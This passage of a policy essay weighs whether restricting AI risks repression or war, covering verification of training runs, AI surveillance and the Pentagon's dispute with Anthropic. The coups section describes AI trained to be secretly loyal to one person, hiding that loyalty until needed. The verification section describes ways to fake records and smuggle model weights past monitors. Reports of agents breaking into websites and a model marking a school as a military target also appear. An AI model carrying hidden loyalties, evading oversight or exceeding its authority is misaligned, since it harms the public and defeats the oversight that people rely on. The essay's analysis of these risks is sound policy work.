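In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman respond to this kind of argument by saying that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country overwhelming power, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. Haste would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. If it kept control, a few people would have enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

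The table shows how the two differ, using invented numbers for the value of each outcome to the United States. Losing control of the system and letting China win are both worth 0.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The United States races, certain of keeping control | 5 | 1 |
| The United States races, with a 40% chance of losing control | 3 | 0.6 |

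If American leaders are certain of keeping control, racing is better whether China holds back (5 against 4) or races (1 against 0). With a 40 per cent chance of losing control, the value of racing falls to 60 per cent of what it was, and holding back becomes the better choice if China also holds back. If p is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4p to the United States and racing is worth 3p + 0.6(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 37.5 per cent. Inspections could raise p. But if the chance of losing control were below 20 per cent, racing would be better in this example whatever inspectors found.

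A government that accepts the whole warning therefore has less reason to race than one that believes only that AI is powerful. The claim that warnings encourage a race is strongest if officials hear only the part about AI's power, and Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that some do. This gives advocates reason to be careful about how they describe AI to officials, but it also means that playing down the danger could make a race more attractive.

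Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, questions whether there was a race to superintelligence. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation harder. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, as opposed to an effort to use AI in industry. American claims that China is racing to superintelligence could persuade it to start. His argument also counts against advocates who try to win over Washington by invoking China.

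Chinese companies compete hard, but the Chinese government's fears seem different. GZERO Media reports that China's minister of state security worries about AI weakening the Communist Party's hold on the country and helping foreign spies. Those fears could lead China to restrict AI, but it would do so to protect a dictatorship, with or without help from Western advocates.

### Washington and Beijing

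Within days, Trump rejected Amodei's proposal to pace AI development, on the grounds that the United States could lose its lead over China. Less than two weeks later, he and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

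The channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that a similar break-in was an accident and not an attack. That will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

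The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for cooperation to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump said that AI had some negative aspects and needed care, but that he opposed any globalist regulation of it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports this contrast.

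The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". This was a new position for him, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. A growing number of technology outages had put him under pressure at home, and he had replaced the White House's cyber director over them. Outages and runaway agents may have changed his tone more than any open letter did.

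AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described a more definite result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does not limit how powerful AI may become, and neither side has explained how it would check the other's software.

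The rivalry continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures but also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

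### The three claims so far

The enforcement claim is largely untested, because no government has yet enforced a limit on how capable an AI system may be. Disclosure laws have not led to repression, but nobody expected them to. American chip controls come closest to strict enforcement. Stopping Chinese customers from renting chips abroad requires checking who the customers are, which is close to what SB 1047 would have required of cloud companies. American officials rejected that kind of check as a safety measure but adopted a version of it to compete with China.

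Biden's use of the Defense Production Act is the best example for the claim that alarm about AI becomes a pretext for executive power, but it was narrow and short-lived. The Force could turn into something worse, though its stated purpose is to stay ahead of China.

The absence of serious abuse so far should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose that in 2023 somebody saw a 50 per cent chance that alarm about AI would eventually lead to repressive powers. If that was correct, there might still have been a 60 per cent chance of seeing none by the end of 2026, because such powers can take years to develop. If it was wrong, the chance of seeing none might have been 95 per cent. The person should now lower the estimate from 50 per cent to

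(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39 per cent.

The claim that warnings have brought a race has the most support, but mainly for companies. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic say that warnings helped to create those companies. The evidence is much weaker for governments. The competition between the United States and China began earlier and has obvious commercial and military motives, and the administration that talks most about winning it calls the warnings alarmist.

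## Would leaving AI unrestricted be safer for liberty and peace?

Both restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted could do harm. AI-safety advocates mainly answer their critics by arguing that tyranny and war are more likely without restrictions. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and asked for "bright red lines" against abuses by democratic governments, as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The evidence for the advocates' argument is strongest on surveillance, which is also the problem that limits on training AI would do least to address.

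### Surveillance without the staff

Watching a whole population used to take many people. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post by an OpenAI employee, points out that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used one per cent of the population as informants in addition to its full-time staff. A dictator had to keep such people loyal, because any of them could leak a file or ignore an order. Obedient AI agents would remove that difficulty.

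AI could greatly reduce the labour needed for mass surveillance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a country has 340 million people, and its government can collect an average of 5,000 words a day that each of them writes, says or receives. Somebody who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day can cover 24 people, so the government would need about 14 million readers. At 10 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process, about four for every three words), a small language model could read everything for about $230,000 a day, or $83 million a year.

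People would still have some of the work to do. In a country of 340 million, a model that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day would produce 340,000 false alarms a day. Checking them all would overwhelm a police force that needs evidence for a court, but a government that only wants to frighten people could skip the checking.

The OpenAI employee's example is a tax office staffed by AI agents. Its leaders could order investigations of their political enemies on a huge scale, and each agent might behave properly without knowing why its target was chosen. A human inspector who follows the news may realize that the choice was political.

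Governments already use AI for surveillance and repression. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems.

| Country | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety | Reads car number plates |
| Britain | Live facial recognition vans | Compare passing faces with a police watchlist |
| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Selected welfare applications for investigation |
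| Israel | Lavender | Picks out suspected militants in Gaza |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Flags people in Xinjiang for the police |
| Russia | Sfera | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

The researchers expected the features that make abuse easier to vary with the type of government, but found them in both democracies and autocracies. Police used data that other agencies had collected, laws left gaps, and staff neglected the human checks meant to catch mistakes. The study cannot show how often AI leads to such abuse, because it covers only six systems, selected partly because public information about them was available. The cases also differ greatly in severity. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after a 2023 trial showed bias, while the Chinese platform helped send large numbers of Uyghurs to detention camps.

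None of the six systems needs anything close to superintelligence. The Chinese one was running years before ChatGPT. A cap on training runs, or even a worldwide ban on superintelligence, would leave all of them in place, so advocates cannot claim that a ban would end AI surveillance. Rules on how governments use AI, such as the European Union's ban on social scoring, would help more. A cap might still keep future systems from becoming better at surveillance.

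### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using a special version of Claude in March 2025, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and warfare in which weapons kill without a human decision. That autumn it asked to be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for such weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. American agencies can, for instance, buy from brokers personal data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by the radio station WFMD said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

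On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. President Biden had used the same law to obtain safety reports. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to the armed forces and as indispensable to them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

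Two courts, applying different laws, have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it.

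The federal appeals court in Washington has been more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the label while it heard the case because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse authorised work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

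On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

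The dispute supports the advocates' reply, because officials used security powers against an AI company for reasons unrelated to human extinction. They wanted fewer limits on AI, and in January Hegseth had told his department to replace "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI with realism. However, a Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief in November that supports the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). This use of a company's warnings against it is a small example of what the pretext claim predicts.

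The government also has a reasonable argument about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold its technology is a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. That would justify changing suppliers, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but not stopping a contractor from using Claude for its civilian customers.

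Critics of AI-safety advocacy can argue from the case that an administration which did this much with procurement law could do more if Congress let it license every large training run. For example, it could delay a licence for a company that criticised it and call the delay a safety review.

Company promises are a weak alternative to law. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI took on Pentagon work and says its contracts prohibit using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Zier thinks the real test will be the safeguards and monitoring, and warns that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Models may also do what a company's rules prohibit. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in a November 2026 test, researchers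 asked leading models to mark military targets in images. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses to plain requests about drone images. In satellite photographs of an Iranian town, it marked a school in 69 per cent of responses. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

### Could AI replace the people who refuse?

Leaders who try to seize power illegally need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. South Korea's special forces commander testified that President Yoon ordered him in December 2024 to drag lawmakers out of parliament, and that he did not pass the order on.

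Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard even in established democracies. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Such systems could help a coup in several ways:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him alone.
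- Someone who builds AI for the armed forces could train it to be secretly loyal to him, and the loyalty might stay hidden until he needed it.
- A few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it to outwit everyone else.

A simple model shows why the number of helpers matters. If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, all 20 will obey only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If AI cuts the number to three, the chance rises to 73 per cent. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so coups are less predictable than the model implies, but when a leader needs fewer people, there are still fewer who could refuse.

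One objection is that armies consist of people, and no country could replace its infantry with machines today. The OpenAI employee answers that a ruler would not need to, because the government already has a monopoly on force and an obedient AI bureaucracy would be enough. This is only partly convincing, because AI officials could audit opponents and cancel their permits but could not clear a parliament if the soldiers refused. Over the next few years, a gradual slide into persecution therefore seems more plausible than a sudden AI coup.

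If several companies sell systems of similar ability, a president's opponents can use them too, so Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several parties, and want governments to buy from several suppliers. However, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that as models that are good at hacking spread, smaller groups will be able to cause serious political disruption. But switching off a city's power is much easier than governing the city afterwards, so for coups in particular, a monopoly on powerful AI looks more dangerous than its spread.

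Fear of coups could also become a pretext. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong described a cynical view, without endorsing it, in which leaders install allies to supervise AI companies, or speed up the race with China, so that their own side makes any seizure of power. Another reader replied that only one small group can win such a contest, so hardly anyone should expect to belong to that group.

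No AI-enabled coup has happened, and the case for expecting one rests on a plausible mechanism and on past coups that failed for lack of helpers. Davidson and colleagues recommend mostly mild remedies, including rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and more oversight of frontier projects. Inspectors would have to examine AI models and the people who control them, but could leave ordinary computer users alone. A ban on superintelligence would go further and, while it held, prevent the most capable of these systems from existing.

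### What a state that is falling behind might do

An unrestricted race could also give the losing state a reason to attack. The commitment problem arises even without a ban to enforce, because the leader cannot credibly promise restraint after winning. Without inspectors, the losing state would also have to guess how close the leader was to winning.

There is a precedent from the spring of 1914, when the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how far this reasoning led to the First World War, but it made German leaders readier to risk war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, think an "AI cold war dynamic" could conceivably make fighting more likely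 and draw attention away from other dangers, but they do not estimate the probability.

The attack might be on Taiwan instead of a data centre. China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. American export controls already keep the best chips from China, so a blockade of Taiwan would damage Chinese AI less than American AI, though it would ruin Chinese trade. Those controls are also restrictions, but unlike a limit that both countries accepted, they bind only one side and are meant to preserve an American lead.

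History gives some reassurance that competition over AI need not lead to war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China when they were acquiring the bomb. A state that is behind in AI can also hope to catch up by copying, unlike a state that is behind in battleships. If a lead lasts only six months, waiting is safer than war. The advocates' argument is therefore strongest if AI can improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes permanent. People who doubt that AI can improve this quickly have less reason to expect a war over it.

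### One project run by the state

Critics have a strong reply. A government that feared these dangers might take over advanced AI development and run it as a single secret project in the name of safety. That would create a danger of a coup, because a president would control the most capable systems with no rival supplier at home. Other countries would also see the project as a national bid for dominance, adding a danger of war.

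Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted such a project in 2024, and some safety advocates have proposed an international version. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders bill would instead stop everyone, including the government, from building superintelligence.

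| | For a single project | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Companies at home would stop racing each other | Foreign rivals might speed up |
| Theft | Guards could protect one project better than five | A spy would have to get into only one |
| Accountability | Elected officials would replace company executives | Secrecy could hide abuses from courts and voters |
| Safety | The best researchers could work together and take their time | Nobody outside could check their work or try another approach |

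Whether leaving AI unrestricted is safer depends on which disaster one fears most. Suppose each project's leader has a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power. With a single project, the risk of a successful takeover is 5 per cent if nobody can resist its AI. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, but the other four have comparable systems and may stop the attempt. Five projects therefore carry a lower risk of takeover than one if the others would stop more than about 78 per cent of attempts.

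Suppose instead that the 5 per cent is the chance that a project loses control of a superintelligent system. If the other four projects could not stop that system, having five projects would carry the full 23 per cent risk, compared with 5 per cent for one. People who worry mainly about runaway AI will therefore find centralisation more attractive than people who worry mainly about dictators. In a December 2024 analysis, Forethought tentatively concluded that the West should not have just one such project, mainly because that would concentrate power. It found the effects on the race and on security hard to predict.

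In its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse and sue because it was a private company. Engineers in a state project could do little more than resign. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and he was right. Competition between companies protects the public from a power-hungry company executive better than it does from a government, which can buy from whichever company objects least.

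### Judging both sides by one standard

A fair comparison between restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted would cover the same number of years on both sides and count only the harm that a restriction adds or prevents. For example, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act without any new AI law, so critics cannot count that power as a harm added by a new law. Critics tend to compare the worst that a treaty could lead to with life as it is now, and advocates tend to compare a treaty that works with the worst that a race could lead to.

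Both sides should also have to meet the same standard of evidence. Nobody has yet seen a limit on computing power turn a democracy into a police state, or AI replace the soldiers in a coup. India's Emergency is only an analogy for the first and the failed Soviet coup is only an analogy for the second, so anyone who accepts one as a warning or dismisses it as speculation should treat the other the same way. AI surveillance, by contrast, is already happening, but a critic can accept all the evidence for it and still oppose a limit on training, since such a limit would not stop it.

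The answer depends on the restriction. A law requiring AI companies to test their models for hidden loyalties adds so little to the state's power that even a small chance of exposing a plot would justify it. A ban on AI research would give officials far more power over individuals, so its supporters would have to show that it prevents a correspondingly larger danger.

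## Can AI be restricted without a police state or a war?

How much a limit on AI threatens liberty depends on the powers used to enforce it, so most of the proposed safeguards try to reduce those powers. Some would hide data from inspectors, and others would place binding limits on officials, foreign governments or the advocates themselves.

### Checking a training run without reading it

Since 2023, researchers have been designing ways to check whether a company broke a rule without showing inspectors its trade secrets or its customers' private messages. Most of the designs rely on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file or find a second file that matches it. A company can therefore hand over a hash today and prove later which file it had.

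Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme for large training runs:

1. Governments follow new AI chips from the factory and keep a register of who owns them.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model it is working on and saves a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.
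3. The company keeps a record of every run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. It gives the inspector only hashes of these records.
4. The inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the saved hashes.
5. The company loads the real records into a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes, repeats short stretches of the training to see whether the records are genuine, and tests whether the run broke a rule.
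6. The inspector learns the result but never sees the data or the model.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a forbidden training run used 1 per cent of a company's chips, a sample of 230 would include at least one of them nine times out of ten (1 − 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.90). Shavit estimated that, in a world with 10 million chips, about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, the same formula gives about 2,300 inspectors.

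Shavit's scheme weakens the claim that enforcing limits on AI would require a police state, because officials would check data-centre chips and leave personal computers alone. Shavit considers policing people's own computers ethically unacceptable. The scheme also helps answer the claim about an AI race, since two rivals could each check that the other was keeping to the limits without revealing their models.

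But parts of it don't exist yet. Nobody has a reliable test for a faked training record, and researchers have already fooled similar tests. Chips that train AI can also model the climate, and the software cannot easily distinguish the two uses, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. A month after a training run ends, the company may have already copied the finished model elsewhere.

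*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, proposes six layers of checking so that one can fail without ruining the rest. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues think that without much more research, a cheat could probably get around the technical layers. The human layers are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also expects low-tech methods to be critical if governments need verification soon. In the near future, then, inspectors would depend most on the methods that look most like police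 work. Scher and Thiergart also suggest building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from military sites, so that monitoring them closely exposes less about those other sites.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre through its cables and send the inspector only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre would give the company a copy of the signal to the inspector, so it could check that nothing else was getting out. The inspector could later demand the records behind any hash, and the company would send them to a sealed facility for checking. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random demands would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

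Nobody has built the device. A company could also hide stolen data in tiny variations in a model's answers. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, it could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days. Another approach would have the chip itself certify what it has computed, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this still needs research before governments could rely on it for AI chips.

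The company would also have to keep everything it had hashed for as long as the agreement required, which creates a privacy problem because a chatbot's records include what users typed. Inspectors would not read the records, but police with a court order could, and so could a government that no longer sought court orders.

### Legal limits on officials

Better engineering cannot stop a government from demanding those records, so the answer to the pretext claim has to be a legal one. The simplest is to limit whom a rule covers. A rule that applies only to very large training runs gives officials no excuse to question a student. That protection fails if officials can lower the threshold on their own, as they could under the Sanders bill. A more careful law would leave any change to the threshold to the legislature.

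Requiring warrants would protect people the rule was never meant to reach. An inspector could enter a registered data centre as a condition of its licence, but would need evidence and a judge's permission to search a home for hidden chips. Foreign inspectors can work under a warrant requirement. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Senate insisted on a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that a site's owner refused. Warrants fail to protect people when judges hear only the government's side in secret, as happened with the bulk collection of phone records.

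Expiry dates did little to restrain the Patriot Act, because an ordinary majority was enough to renew it. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency there lapses after 21 days unless parliament extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of members. During COVID-19 the government avoided these rules by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which a minister kept renewing for two years.

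For AI, an expiry date has another drawback, because a rival could prepare while waiting for the restrictions to end. Legislators could avoid this by making the limit on training permanent and letting only the powers to search premises and question people expire.

Independent overseers can expose abuse if the president cannot remove them. The board that reviewed the phone programme lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, but federal judges are much harder to dismiss.

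The most direct safeguard for the stored chatbot records would be a ban on using them for other purposes. Singapore's government promised that its COVID-19 tracing data would be used only for tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Parliament soon restricted police access to cases of serious crime. Australia had put its promise into law in 2020, with penalties of up to five years in prison. An AI law could copy Australia's and also require companies to delete the records as soon as inspectors had finished with them, so that a later government could not read them even if it repealed the ban.

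### Who orders an inspection or a strike

Domestic law does not reassure a country that expects to be bombed. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused country cannot block it alone, but the council can still stop a plainly abusive one. Yet no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation is itself a hostile act. Choosing sites at random, as Shavit proposes for chips, would remove the need for an accusation.

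Graduated penalties give governments options between ignoring a small breach and bombing. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size, and sanctions or embargoes on countries that automate too much of their economy or let general-purpose AI into military command. The automation proposal shows how a list of penalties can widen what an agreement covers. Nobody has defined "too much" automation, and a government could use the phrase against any competitor with successful factories. Such penalties would also be hard to impose on the United States or China, because sanctions on either would badly hurt the countries imposing them.

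Members could require a collective decision before anyone uses force, for instance a finding from the inspectors and the votes of three-quarters of the members. This would stop a single frightened government from claiming the treaty's permission to strike, which it could do under MIRI's draft. If the UN Security Council made the decision, the United States and China could each veto an attack on itself. That would weaken enforcement against the two countries most likely to develop superintelligence, but an attack on either would also be the most likely to start a nuclear war.

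A treaty could also exclude force and rely on trade restrictions, as the Montreal Protocol does. A state that thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence might attack anyway, so excluding force would reduce the danger of war without removing it. Researchers have worked less on how to respond to violations than on how to monitor chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verification and enforcement, but doesn't analyze what happens after a violation is detected.

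### Citizens' assemblies and defensive technology

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to decide which risks to take. Assemblies of people with varied backgrounds would discuss experts' proposals for reducing existential risk, and a wider public would then vote on whether to approve them. Cremer and Kemp expect such groups to judge better than a few similar experts, because members of a diverse group are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also expect voters to act as a fail-safe, since people rarely agree to be sacrificed for an abstract calculation. Their proposal addresses the pretext claim, because a minister could not gain a new power simply by announcing that survival required it.

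Some countries have tried such assemblies. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the 2021 law dropped or weakened many of them. A government can ignore an assembly, or choose a question that favours the answer it wants. Assemblies may also fail to protect rights when citizens are frightened, given how many people in the pandemic surveys were willing to give up their own. An American assembly also cannot bind the Chinese government.

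Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather reduce the need for central control. His November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" calls for "d/acc" (defensive, decentralised or democratic acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. If a laboratory-made virus could not spread, governments would have less reason to watch everyone who might make one. Defence also helps answer the race claim, because falling behind a rival is less frightening if the rival cannot easily attack.

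Cremer and Kemp had already questioned the broader idea of developing safer technologies first. They doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which inventions will be dangerous, and don't see why fine-tuning the pace of many technologies would be easier than banning a few. AI is a good example, since a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who break in. Defences against known attacks might also be useless against a superintelligence that invented new attacks.

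Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested first making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that failed, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so a president could not switch off a critic's data centre and leave an ally's running. The three bodies would still hold enormous power over the economy, and someone would have to replace or refit the chips already in use.

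### What advocates can do

Advocates cannot write these limits into law, but they can choose what to ask for. A campaigner could say, "We want licences for training runs above 10²⁵ operations. We oppose the monitoring of personal computers and will fight any bill that includes it." Journalists and legislators could then hold the campaigner and the government to that statement.

Leahy and Alfour do part of this. They say which limits they oppose, and they would bind no country until enough others had joined. But in the same essay they complain that AI companies publish their key techniques, don't require security clearances and lose staff to China, and they contrast these companies with the arms maker Lockheed Martin. They don't demand secrecy laws or the vetting of scientists, but an official who wanted either could quote the essay.

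Its "right to self-defense" against countries that pursue superintelligence has a similar weakness, because it does not specify who decides whether a country is doing so. Advocates who reject unilateral force should say so in the same paragraph as the threat. They should avoid promising that their policies will keep their own country ahead. Policymakers in Washington listen to that argument, but it gives Chinese officials good reason to doubt that the proposed treaty is about safety.

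Governments can act on advocates' warnings and ignore their conditions. The atomic scientists of 1945 asked for openness and got a secrecy law, and a think tank has used Anthropic's warnings to defend the Pentagon's action against the company. Careful wording does little to restrain a president who already has emergency powers. It helps more when a new law is being written, because sponsors who want advocates' support may have to accept their conditions. Advocates can also testify against officials who later misuse the law. Officials will find it harder to call a power essential for survival if the people who warned of the danger say it isn't.

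### Emergencies and cheap training

Most of these safeguards depend on governments having time to follow procedures. If an AI system killed thousands of people, legislators might suspend the safeguards within days. Democracies also break their own emergency rules, as some did during the pandemic. American law guaranteed that census answers would stay confidential, but Congress lifted the protection for the war in March 1942. The next year, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington, D.C. Deleting data early, or never collecting it, is the safeguard most likely to survive a panic.

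Cheap training is the harder problem because it would weaken the safeguards even in calm times. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. About a million AI chips may have no traceable owner. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but that figure rests on a single study. A site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

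The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to match one of the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimates rely on MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, and on a further assumption that better methods reduce the computation needed by two-thirds each year.

| Hidden H100s | What an observer would see | With 2025 methods | Three years later | Five years later |
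|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | An unusually large cooling plant | 1.6 years | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital | 16 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 160 years | 6 years | 8 months |

With the methods of 2025, a limit aimed at large producers would cover almost everyone who could train a frontier model. Within five years at this rate, it would miss people who could train one without being found by satellite. Inspection designs that protect privacy would not help find them, because those designs check data centres that inspectors already know about.

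Governments would then have to search far more private property or let the limit lapse and depend on defences like Buterin's, unless they had slowed progress by policing research. Neither Shavit nor MIRI's drafters would extend enforcement to personal computers. Legislators could write that into the law now, with a clause that ends the limit once enforcing it would require searching homes without evidence against the people who live there. A government that believed the alternative was extinction would be under great pressure to repeal the clause.
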